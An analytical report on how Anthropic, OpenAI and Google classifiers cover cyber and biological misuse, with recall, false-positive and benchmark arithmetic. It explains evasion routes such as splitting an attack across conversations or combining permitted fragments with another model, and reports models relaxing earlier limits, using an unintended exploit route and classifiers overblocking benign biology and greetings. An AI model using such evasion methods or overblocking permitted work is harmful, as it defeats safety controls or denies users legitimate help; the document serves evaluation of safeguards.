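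The classifier can't judge a request only by whether it involves a binary, because reverse engineering malware is in the benign tier and usually means taking a binary apart. It has to let an analyst work out what a malicious program does while blocking a search for exploitable mistakes in a legitimate one, even though the tools and much of the reasoning are the same.

The high-uplift test is relevant again because of the latest models. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, a difference of about 150 flaws. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Those missed bugs are what the original policy called high uplift. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos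 5.2, and Anthropic has let Fable search source code since version 5.1. If Fable 5.2 finds such bugs in source code, the public has access to a capability that the Fable 5 policy was meant to withhold.

Allowing models to search for flaws may be a good trade. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox, and defenders who can search their own code at that level can repair flaws before anyone exploits them. But coverage now depends on blocking the step from flaw to exploit, so Anthropic relies more on its exploit classifiers than it did when it also limited searching.

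### How OpenAI and Google divide the territory

OpenAI's cyber policy depends more visibly on the account, with wider access planned for vetted defenders and stricter limits for accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same request from the same model, so a tester has to record which kind of account produced each result.

OpenAI's risk thresholds also group skills that Anthropic's policy separates. For instance, the Critical rating of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models covers both finding unknown flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic's rules for Fable allow a user to ask for help finding such flaws in source code, but not for help exploiting them. However, OpenAI's rating describes the models' abilities, not which requests its classifiers block.

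For their Gemini probes, Google's researchers sorted requests into attacks, harmless security questions and ordinary requests. They had no separate category for work that is criminal unless authorised, which is how Anthropic classifies exploit development and penetration testing.

### ExploitBench as a test of coverage

Anthropic's most detailed published evidence on exploit development comes from ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley introduced in 2026. The benchmark uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build an exploit. Anthropic is worried about attackers working backwards from published patches in this way.

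ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress through 16 flags arranged in five levels. At the bottom, the model reaches the faulty code and reproduces the crash. Further up, it can read and write memory at will, and at the top it runs code of its own choosing. Automatic checks award the flags, repeating the tests with different memory layouts so a model cannot succeed by copying one address into its answer.

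Anthropic tested the model on each flaw ten times, for a total of 410 episodes. In half of them the model made one uninterrupted attempt, and in the other half the software prompted it to continue if it stopped early. Each episode could last up to 300 turns, and in each turn the model acts once and sees the result. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.44 flags in the uninterrupted attempts and achieved full code execution on more than half of the flaws. With the prompting, it averaged 10.75 flags, which Anthropic compares with 5.56 for Opus 4.8.

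Anthropic reports in Fable 5's system card that the model's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. The observed miss rate is 0.73% (3/410), with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 0.15% to 2.1%.

That interval is too narrow because it treats the episodes as independent. They are ten attempts at each of 41 flaws, and whatever made one attempt hard to detect may have affected the others on the same flaw. If all three misses came from one flaw, it would be fairer to count one miss in 41, which would put the upper end of the interval at about 13%. Anthropic doesn't say how the misses were distributed across the flaws or what happened in those three episodes, which may have produced working exploits or ended before the model did anything worth flagging.

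Flagged episodes lasted 27 turns on average. The task states its goal at the start, so a classifier that reacted to the request alone would have fired on the first turn. The delay suggests that in many episodes the classifiers reacted to the exploit as it developed. Some flags may also have come very late, since up to about a quarter of the flagged episodes could have lasted 100 turns or more if the others ended almost immediately.

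By turn 27, a capable model could have read the patch, identified the flaw in the code and perhaps reproduced the crash. These steps are low on ExploitBench's scale and far from code execution, but an expert could continue from there with other tools.

In the launch post for Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress on these tasks". It based this on cyber tests where nobody tried to evade the safeguards and the system blocked responses that triggered the classifiers instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. The statement is consistent with a 27-turn average if Fable captured no flags in those turns, or if Anthropic scored a blocked run as zero even when Fable had already captured flags. The system card does not report how many flags Fable 5 had captured at each block, which would settle the question.

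The fallback makes those turns more important because, if Opus 4.8 continues from the same conversation after a block, it starts with whatever Fable 5, the stronger model, has already worked out. Anthropic based its conclusion that Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8 on how consistently the classifiers fired, not on a published test of this handover. A direct test would let Fable 5 run until the block, let Opus 4.8 finish, and compare the result with Opus 4.8 working alone.

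The length of the episodes also makes a high score easier to reach. As a rough model, suppose the classifiers have the same chance of firing on every turn. An average wait of 27 turns implies a chance of 1/27, or 3.7%, per turn. The chance that an attempt of n turns escapes is then:

P(no flag in n turns) = (1 − 1/27)ⁿ

This is about 1 in 80,000 for 300 turns, about 2% for 100 turns and about 69% for ten turns. Real detection won't be this regular, since some turns are much more revealing than others. But the calculation shows how a system could flag nearly every long attempt and still miss many short ones. So the ExploitBench figure shouldn't be applied to an attacker who needs only a few turns of help. It also covers only exploit development against a single program, not ransomware, industrial sabotage or movement through a network.

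### Recall on labelled examples

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the wider list, using a cyber harm coverage set with examples from both the prohibited and high-risk tiers. It measured recall and reports that the classifiers "fully saturate this evaluation", meaning that they flagged essentially everything in the set.

How much this proves depends on the examples, which Anthropic does not describe in detail. It does not say how many there were, who labelled them, whether they were single requests or long sessions, whether they were plainly worded or disguised, or how closely they resembled the classifiers' training data. A perfect score on fifty blunt requests for ransomware would be much weaker evidence than one on five thousand recorded agent sessions. Having only an aggregate score matters less if saturation means 100%, since every category must then have a perfect score, but if it means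 99%, the misses could all fall in one small category.

Even with those details, recall on labelled examples would measure only whether the classifier flags an activity, not how much help a person got before the flag. A saturated test is also no longer useful for comparing versions, because an improved classifier can't score higher.

Anthropic ran related tests on vulnerability finding, with separate sets for binaries and source code. The tests used real traffic, so they reflect what people ask. The company took the samples from the output of its monitoring probes and had a language model grade them, so that staff did not have to read customers' conversations. Both choices could hide misses, because the sample excludes any vulnerability search that the probes failed to pick up, and the test does not reveal mistakes that the grader and the classifier share.

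The classifier that Anthropic added when it brought Fable 5 back on 1 July blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, Poireault wrote. That figure is recall for a single method of attack, measured after the developer knew about the method and had trained against it, so it doesn't apply to other methods. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra is not comparable to any of the figures above, because it measures the model's own refusals without the classifiers.

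According to Pogorelec, cyber blocks fell by about 60% in early testing of Fable 5.2, while Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. Both can be true if nearly all the blocks that disappeared were on permitted work. Traffic counts alone can't establish that, because a classifier that has become worse at catching attacks also blocks less. Establishing it would require running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful examples, preferably ones hard enough that neither classifier catches nearly all of them.

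### Attacks that unfold in stages

Writing an exploit is usually only one part of an attack. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 calls an AI agent's ability to carry out several parts "agentic hacking", and Anthropic designed the classifiers to cover those parts as well as exploitation. Placing the usual stages of an attack in Anthropic's four tiers shows what the classifiers have to tell apart.

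| Stage | What the attacker does | Tier | Lawful work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Lists the target's reachable systems | Low-risk dual use | A company checking what it exposes to the internet |
| Access | Gets in with an exploit or a stolen password | High-risk dual use | A penetration test |
| Spread | Gains wider permissions and moves to other machines | High-risk dual use | The same test at a later point |
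| Concealment | Evades security software and alters logs | Prohibited | A check on whether alarms work |
| Effect | Copies data out or encrypts it for ransom | Prohibited | A backup or disk encryption |

The strongest models can link these stages by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran Mythos 5 on simulated networks before release. The model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones, a small company network. It reached step 21 of 23 on Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that Mythos Preview had solved in three of ten attempts. The institute judged that Mythos 5 can attack small, weakly protected company networks once it is inside them. The simulations had no defenders who responded to alarms, so the results are weaker evidence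 about well-guarded networks. Anthropic published these findings in the Fable 5 system card.

A policy that lists activities makes some of this easier to police. The classifier can interrupt an attack by recognising a single step, such as the model using stolen passwords to move from one machine to another, without deciding whether the user is a criminal. Steps that look like ordinary administration are harder to police. Encrypting a folder on a remote server is routine, but it is also the central act of a ransomware attack. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the offensive tasks in its own safeguard tests are that simple.

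For steps of this kind, the evidence has to build up. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is an attack, and that each of a series of ordinary-looking steps is three times as common in attacks as in lawful work. If the steps are independent, the odds of an attack after n of them are:

odds after n steps = (1 / 9,999) × 3ⁿ

After one step, the probability of an attack is 0.03%. After five it is 2.4%, and blocking at that point would be wrong about 40 times for each time it was right. After ten it is 86%. No single step is suspicious enough to justify a block, so a classifier that judged each one separately would never fire. Tracking the whole session would eventually give a classifier enough evidence to justify a block.

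There is some evidence that Anthropic's classifiers keep track of the steps in an operation. Anthropic reports that the security firm 10a Labs tested them on a ransomware task and found that they reacted to the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together, not only to risky keywords. The design allows for this, because Anthropic's earlier exchange classifiers read the answer together with the prompt, and a model's internal activations reflect the earlier text in its context as well as the latest word.

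Coverage also depends on what the first-stage probe passes on, since the second classifier can catch only what it receives. Anthropic described the Fable 5 probe as passing on traffic that looked suspicious, but described the Fable 5.1 probe as passing on anything related to cybersecurity. If the design changed along with the wording, the second, more compute-intensive classifier now receives many more of the innocent-looking steps, as long as they are recognisably about security. This would improve coverage but require more computing.

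The model's own refusal training can also help it take earlier requests into account. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 judged conversations as a whole. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, it refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. Mythos 5.1 was less dependable and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. The tests covered subjects other than hacking and ran without the production classifiers, but they suggest that developers can't assume this skill will carry over from one version to the next.

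All of this depends on the evidence being in one conversation. In the example above, ten steps in a single session give a probability of 86%. The same ten steps split across two new conversations give 2.4% in each, and a classifier that receives only one conversation cannot use evidence from the other. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such fragments would interrupt a great deal of ordinary work.

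The problem is harder still when the policy permits every fragment. Anthropic wants Fable to explain a class of flaw, repair an example of it and write a test for the repair. A person can collect the answers and have another model combine them, as outside testers of Fable 5.1 did in a few sessions. The classifier may then have applied the policy correctly to every exchange it saw, and its recall on labelled examples would be unaffected, even though the person ended up with an exploit.

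Detecting this requires a system that compares conversations, which is partly why Anthropic stored Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Stored traffic lets a developer link sessions, but only after the model has given its answers, so the developer can only suspend the account, warn others or improve the classifier. This kind of monitoring is also limited for businesses that use the model without data retention. And if the second model belongs to another company or runs on the attacker's own computer, Anthropic's records contain only the part of the work that looked harmless.

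## What biology classifiers cover

Anthropic designs its safeguards for biology and chemistry around two kinds of attacker: a person with little training who wants a weapon that already exists, and a well-funded team of experts that wants to develop a new one. Fable 5 has separate classifiers for each. Anthropic's cyber policy instead sorts requests by activity.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic calls the first threat CB-1, short for chemical and biological weapons threat model 1. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage.

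Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 meets the CB-1 threshold, but treats it as though it does. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, Mythos 5 scored 56%, while human experts averaged 22%. A high score on written questions doesn't prove that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help. Anthropic classifies a model this strong as CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't.

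The narrow classifier, which blocks a small selection of weapons-related requests, is the main real-time defence against CB-1. Known weapons suit this approach because specialists can list the dangerous materials and the steps towards using them, and most biology students never ask about anything on such a list. Anthropic can turn the list into written rules and generate training examples from it, as it did for its first Constitutional Classifiers.

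Anthropic defines a model as having CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team could then go from first design to working weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

CB-2 refers to weapons that don't exist yet, so nobody can list them. A team working on one would spend much of its time on problems that legitimate laboratories also have, such as choosing between candidate designs or working out why an experiment failed. A classifier trained to recognise weapons-related content could let through most requests for help with these problems.

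For Fable 5, Anthropic therefore added a broad classifier that restricts a whole type of scientific work. The system card says it restricts frontier research capabilities in biology, which fits the threat. Anthropic's launch post describes a much wider scope, saying that Fable falls back to Opus 4.8 on most requests related to biology and chemistry.

The narrow classifier blocks the answer when it flags a request, while the broad one, in Claude's own apps, passes the request to Opus 4.8, which also has a narrow classifier. Someone who asks Fable 5 for help with a known weapon should therefore be blocked on either model, while someone with an advanced research question gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

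So the broad classifier withholds only the difference in ability between the two models. That difference is modest on the virology test, where Opus 4.8 scored 47%, also far above the experts. The case for the broad classifier depends on whether Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at the work CB-2 describes.

### The evidence for the broad classifier

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It expects the model to speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and to raise their chances of success. It also thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Because of these concerns, Anthropic added the broad classifier without waiting for a model that clearly crossed the threshold.

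The strongest single piece of evidence came from an exercise in plant pathology, the study of plant diseases. Participants had to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, which let Anthropic study whether the model could substitute for rare expertise without asking anyone to design a weapon.

Six teams took part, each made up of a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. All the teams used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

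The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the teams worked roughly 20 to 48 times as fast. This is an estimate, because no team did the task without the model.

The ranking is also limited evidence because only six teams took part. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance (3/6 × 2/5). The result is compatible with Anthropic's interpretation that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but a smaller advantage could have remained. No team used Opus 4.8, so the exercise doesn't show how much help a user loses when the broad classifier fires.

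In a more direct comparison, Anthropic asked its models to predict whether modified versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. According to the launch post, Mythos-class models beat a dedicated protein model by reasoning alone, which Anthropic presents as a sign of dual-use risk. But according to the system card, every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards also beat the protein model, including Opus 4.8, so falling back to Opus 4.8 doesn't withhold this ability.

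Mythos 5 had a clearer lead when the models could train on potentially misleading data. Opus 4.8 then did worse than it had without the data, or worse than the dedicated model, while Mythos 5's results held steady. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. This is more relevant to CB-2, since a team that relies on a model in place of a specialist needs it to recognise bad data.

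Other results counted against a CB-2 rating. In one trial, five three-person teams, each including a PhD biologist, used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Across the exercises, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes went ahead with plans even after detecting flaws. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

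The broad classifier also covers chemistry. Expert chemists rated the model's help at or near specialist level, higher than the median rating in biology. In a separate trial, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, although most ratings were moderate. Unlike the plant exercise, this trial had a comparison group, but it was very small.

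These findings justify concern about expert users, but they are weaker support for the classifier's exact scope, and they give no reason to send school genetics questions to an older model. Anthropic chose a wide block because a classifier that separates frontier research from ordinary biology is harder to build, and the block was still wide in version 5.2.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI divides biological and chemical risk in much the same way. The typical attacker is a novice pursuing a known pathogen at its High level and an expert pursuing a new one at its Critical level.

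OpenAI began applying its High safeguards as a precaution with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, reports no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI made the same decision about the reasoning version of GPT-5. The biology safeguards of that period used the two-stage design of a topic filter followed by a reasoning model.

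GPT-6 Astra has a similar system, which now also uses activation-based classifiers. The second stage assigns each answer to a threat category and blocks the high-risk categories. OpenAI says the system also limits the higher-risk dual-use help that ordinary users can get, beyond what the model is trained to refuse. Its examples are troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment and scaling up a restricted process. Someone could ask for either without mentioning a weapon, so the system covers more than weapons-related content. It still covers much less than the block on Fable 5.

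| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical attacker | Someone with basic training | A well-resourced expert or team |
| Anthropic's term | CB-1 | CB-2 |
| OpenAI's term | High | Critical |
| Classifiers on Fable 5 | Narrow: block weapons-related requests | Broad: send most biology and chemistry to Opus |
| Classifiers on GPT-6 Astra | Block high-risk answers and some dual-use laboratory help | No separate broad block; OpenAI is preparing for future models |

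OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for Critical biological ability by asking it to predict the results of real laboratory experiments, and the model fell short of OpenAI's provisional threshold on all four current tests. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models also remain at High. OpenAI and Anthropic both place their models below the upper threshold, but only Anthropic has made its strongest public model unavailable for most biology.

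The difference is partly due to OpenAI's view that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. OpenAI therefore worries less about one dangerous answer getting past one layer. Its refusals, blocks and account bans are meant to make the attacker's process slow and easy to notice.

This could work because even a project that eventually gets its answers would trigger many blocks. Suppose it needs ten answers that the policy forbids, and the system blocks 90% of attempts at random. Each answer would take ten attempts on average, so the project would take about 100 requests. The system would block about 90 of them, giving the developer plenty of reason to review the account.

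Real blocks are not random, though, so an attacker who finds a dependable bypass may need very few attempts for the remaining answers. The argument also fits novices better than experts, because a CB-2 team might need help with only one or two difficult problems.

### How much the classifiers catch

A two-stage system blocks a harmful exchange only if the topic filter passes it on and the reasoning model then blocks it. If the filter passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the reasoning model blocks 90% of those, the system's recall is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). A developer that published only the 90% figure would overstate the system's recall.

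The GPT-6 Astra system card reports the performance of the two stages together. OpenAI tested them on borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators found, and artificial examples of behaviour it has not seen in practice. Specialists checked the examples. OpenAI made the test set difficult on purpose, so the results don't show what share of harmful requests the system catches in ordinary use. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

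Two other sets of published figures cover OpenAI's biology safeguards. OpenAI measured refusal training without the classifiers. SecureBio used its own test, BioTIER, which contains harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology requests. The version of GPT-6 Astra that SecureBio tested had safeguards in place.

| Test result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI: severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
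| OpenAI: dual-use requests handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: requests refused that should be refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

SecureBio's result for GPT-6 Astra is the closest figure in the table to the recall of a complete system. It doesn't isolate the classifiers' recall, because it also counts refusals by the model itself and answers that avoid the substance of the question. From one model to the next, the share of requests that got through fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% to 4.7%.

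Refusal training alone scored 99.8% on OpenAI's severe requests, while a version with more safeguards scored only 82.9% on SecureBio's. Extra safeguards should increase refusals, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of requests. SecureBio decided for itself which requests a model should refuse, and OpenAI's policy may permit some of them. The 17.1% shortfall on SecureBio's requests therefore includes both safeguard failures and disagreements about what the safeguards should cover.

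SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk BioTIER requests, using both refusal training and other safeguards. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on its predecessor but remained below that level.

Results for a single task can be much higher. On the DNA-screening task that exposed the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal training, SecureBio found that the early version without biology classifiers refused 2.1% of requests, while the versions with full production safeguards refused 100%. The classifiers evidently covered this task well, but all the requests had the same purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how well they cover the rest of biology.

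Anthropic has published less about recall on Fable 5. Its chapter on chemical and biological risk gives detailed results on what Mythos 5 can do, but no recall figures for either the narrow or the broad classifier. The closest public figures come from Anthropic's research on Constitutional Classifiers, which describes earlier systems aimed at weapons-related content. Those figures don't show how reliably the broad classifier recognises frontier research.

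Google's published work on probes for Gemini deals with cyber misuse, so its error rates don't apply to biology either.

Both companies have reasons to keep some details private. OpenAI tests its safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It has shown them to selected outside experts but not to the public, because the scenarios could help someone plan an attack. It also keeps an internal safeguards report that contains information useful to attackers. This reasoning doesn't obviously apply to an overall recall figure, from which an attacker would learn little about bypassing the safeguards.

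### How biology differs from cybersecurity

With known biological weapons, much of the danger lies in the information itself. In cybersecurity, a client's permission often makes the difference between a crime and legitimate work such as penetration testing, but no client can make it safe to share instructions for a weapon that could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

OpenAI's access rules reflect this difference. OpenAI gives approved life-science organisations some dual-use help that it denies to the public, but no help in its highest-risk categories. A classifier for those categories has to detect the content, even when someone has disguised it, but doesn't need information about the user.

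The broad classifier faces a problem more like the one in cybersecurity. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme could send the same advanced research question, and the exchange may not show which one sent it. The developer can then block both or find out who they are. As coverage extends from known weapons to new ones, it depends more on vetting users.

Even for known weapons, a classifier can't rely on the names of dangerous materials. In SecureBio's tests, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and then kept helping with the forbidden task. Because someone could apply the same advice to a harmful input, as SecureBio warned, the classifier has to assess what the user could learn from the answer.

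The number of legitimate users also affects how wide a block can be. Programmers make up a large part of the market for these models, so a developer that blocked everything related to software flaws would ruin its product for them. Anthropic could block most biology on Fable 5 with less disruption overall. Fallbacks of every kind occurred in fewer than 5% of early sessions, so the biology block affected fewer than 5%, though these included most of the work biologists wanted to do with the model.

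An AI agent connected to a network can carry out parts of a cyberattack itself, and if a classifier flags the attack late, the damage may already be done. Someone making a biological weapon, by contrast, has to work with physical materials and may return to the model many times as things go wrong, which gives the developer more opportunities to notice a pattern. But the classifier processes only the questions and answers, not what happens in the laboratory between them.

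For anyone testing a classifier, the greatest difference between cyber and biology is how to tell whether an answer would have worked. A cyber test can run the attack on an isolated computer. In ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's card, the model has to take control of a remote target and retrieve a secret that the software generates during the test. A second AI system then checks that the model used the intended flaw, because an attack can also succeed through a different one. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in through another one it recalled.

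Nobody can responsibly run the biological equivalent, so developers use substitutes such as harmless organisms, predictions of unpublished results and plans graded by experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one OpenAI test based on 21 private experimental results from seven academics, and another that simulates laboratory work on three harmless organisms.

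Such substitutes can be poor measures of what they stand in for. OpenAI retired a DNA design test because the test scored GPT-6 Astra's designs against the predictions of other AI models. A high score could have meant that Astra had learned to copy those models' mistakes.

These limits change what a classifier test can measure. In cybersecurity, a tester can let an agent work until the classifier stops it, then measure how much of an exploit it has built. Biology tests usually measure the share of expert-labelled requests that a system refuses, which doesn't show how much its other answers would help someone make a weapon. SecureBio noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol did give varied considerably in risk, so two systems with the same refusal rate may not be equally safe.

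Biology tests are also harder for outsiders to repeat than cyber-offence tests, because a good set of requests about known weapons is itself hazardous and its owners have to restrict access to it. ExploitBench, by contrast, is public, so another team can run it on a new model.

Testers can measure much of the coverage of Fable 5's broad classifier with harmless questions from published research, because it is supposed to catch research biology whether or not the request is dangerous. Claude's apps tell users when a fallback occurs, so the blocks are easy to count. This would show which fields the classifier covers and where its coverage stops, but not how well it works when someone tries to hide the subject.

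## False positives and how verified users are exempted

To turn a count of blocked requests into an error rate, a developer has to decide which blocks were mistakes and what to divide their number by. Published figures differ on both points, so they can't be compared directly.

| System | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | Refusals, right or wrong | Exchanges in a month of real traffic |
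| Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions with any fallback, right or wrong | All sessions |
| Fable 5's safeguard on AI development | 0.03% | Requests Anthropic expected to affect | All traffic |
| GPT-6 Astra in SecureBio's tests | 4.7% | Refusals of harmless requests | Harmless biology requests that SecureBio chose |

The 0.03% figure is Anthropic's estimate, reported by Fortune (2026). Only SecureBio's figure is strictly a false-positive rate, because it excludes harmful requests. That figure depends heavily on how closely the harmless requests resemble forbidden ones. The same model refused 2.2% of OpenAI's own harmless biology requests, though that test did not include the production classifiers.

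The first two figures look a hundredfold apart but could describe the same system. A session contains many exchanges, and a single block is enough to count the whole session. If a classifier blocks each exchange with probability p, independently of the others, the share of n-exchange sessions with at least one block is:

share = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the classifier blocks 0.05% of exchanges and blocks are independent, 4.9% of 100-exchange sessions will contain at least one block. For ten-exchange sessions the share is only 0.5%, and the classifier would have to block about 0.5% of exchanges to affect 5% of them. In practice blocks cluster, since someone who asks one virology question often asks several, so the rate per exchange behind a given session figure is higher than this calculation suggests.

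### Why most blocks fall on harmless requests

Take a million exchanges again, 100 of them harmful, and suppose that a classifier has 99% recall. It correctly blocks 99 exchanges. The number of wrongful blocks depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 99 | About 500 | 16.5% |
| 5% | 99 | About 50,000 | 0.2% |

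At the lower false-positive rate, about one in six blocked exchanges would be a real attempt at misuse. At the higher rate, about one in 500 would be. Perfect recall would add only one more correct block in either case, so how much a block reveals about the user depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. A developer that suspended accounts after a single block would mostly suspend innocent customers.

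The 5% row shows what would happen if the classifier triggered on 5% of harmless exchanges. It is not an estimate for Fable 5, because Fable 5's figure counts sessions rather than exchanges and includes correct blocks.

An average across all users also doesn't show which users are blocked most. Suppose biologists send 1% of the million exchanges and receive all 500 wrongful blocks. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.05%, but 5% of biologists' exchanges are blocked. If their sessions last 20 exchanges and the blocks are independent, about 64% of those sessions are interrupted at least once. The website Tech Jack Solutions made the same point about Fable 5, noting that the average is of little use to people whose queries are the type that trigger the classifier.

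### The safety margin as a choice

Some of these blocks are deliberate. Let p now be the probability that a particular request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected damage than answering when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

p > C / (C + H)

If missing a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Almost all requests just above that threshold are harmless, but under that assumption the developer is still right to block them as a safety margin.

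A wider margin is easier to justify when flagged requests fall back to a slightly weaker model, because users lose less than they would from a refusal. This reduces C and so lowers the threshold. H also depends on how much more the stronger model would help an attacker. If the weaker model could give the same help, blocking the stronger one prevents very little harm.

Anthropic can adjust the size of the margin. For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, it made the margin wide enough to block some benign work, such as debugging. Anthropic expected these false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. The margin also helps protect against bypasses, because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

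Anthropic has not used the term "false positive" consistently. When it brought Fable 5 back in July, it applied the term to harmless requests it had chosen to block. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block, and says separately that a wider margin will stop some benign work. Under this narrower definition, a developer could widen its margin, block more harmless requests and report no increase in false positives. A customer comparing two versions needs the total number of harmless requests blocked.

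Telling users about blocks can also make a wider margin necessary. An attacker who sees a block knows that one wording failed and can try another. Anthropic gave this as its reason for originally hiding the safeguard on AI development. In the explanation Willison quotes, the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while it could target hidden ones more narrowly, with very few false positives. After the company made the safeguard visible, a spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

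### Complaints after the June launch

On launch day, CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* quoted Anthropic as saying that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block benign requests.

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, complained on X that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Such a block makes the model close to useless for a cancer researcher. But it was consistent with Anthropic's launch policy of intentionally blocking almost all biology queries, under which a query could be blocked for being about biology even if it had no connection to weapons.

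Other users reported that a one-word greeting had triggered a block. No version of the policy would justify blocking a greeting, but a classifier that reads the whole exchange could have been reacting to earlier messages or attached files. The Executive Brief's headline pairs these reports with Anthropic's "under 5%" figure, which was the share of sessions with a fallback for any reason, not the rate at which greetings were blocked.

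Software developers also reported blocks on standard backend and system configuration work, according to community reports described by Tech Jack Solutions, which did not say how often the blocks happened. General IT and cloud administration belong to the benign tier, so blocks on that work were mistakes or part of the margin. Security professionals had a larger problem, because Anthropic deliberately blocked much of their daily work, including penetration testing.

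One reply to all these complaints is that the public would never have got Mythos 5 without safeguards, so the practical alternative to Fable 5 was Opus 4.8 for everything. On this view, a user who falls back to Opus in one session out of 20 still gains a stronger model for the other 19. Anthropic argues similarly that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

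The argument is convincing for most users. Biologists gained much less from Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 still answered most of their questions, but they could go on using Opus 4.8 as before. The fallback helped people in security less because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, which may also block a request that Fable 5 passes to it. CyberScoop reported a test in which Opus 4.8 tried to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. It succeeded nearly 80% of the time without safeguards and about 1% with them.

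The reply also leaves out a third option, a narrower classifier. Anthropic had one ready for biology within two months of the launch.

### How the rate has changed

In August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier, and in its tests biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. To make the update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. After the update, Fable 5 could interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, help students and give clinicians more support.

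The size of the drop shows how broad the original block was. If the retrained classifier caught as much harmful and dual-use material as the old one, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. Anthropic checked only that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, so it may miss some that the old version caught.

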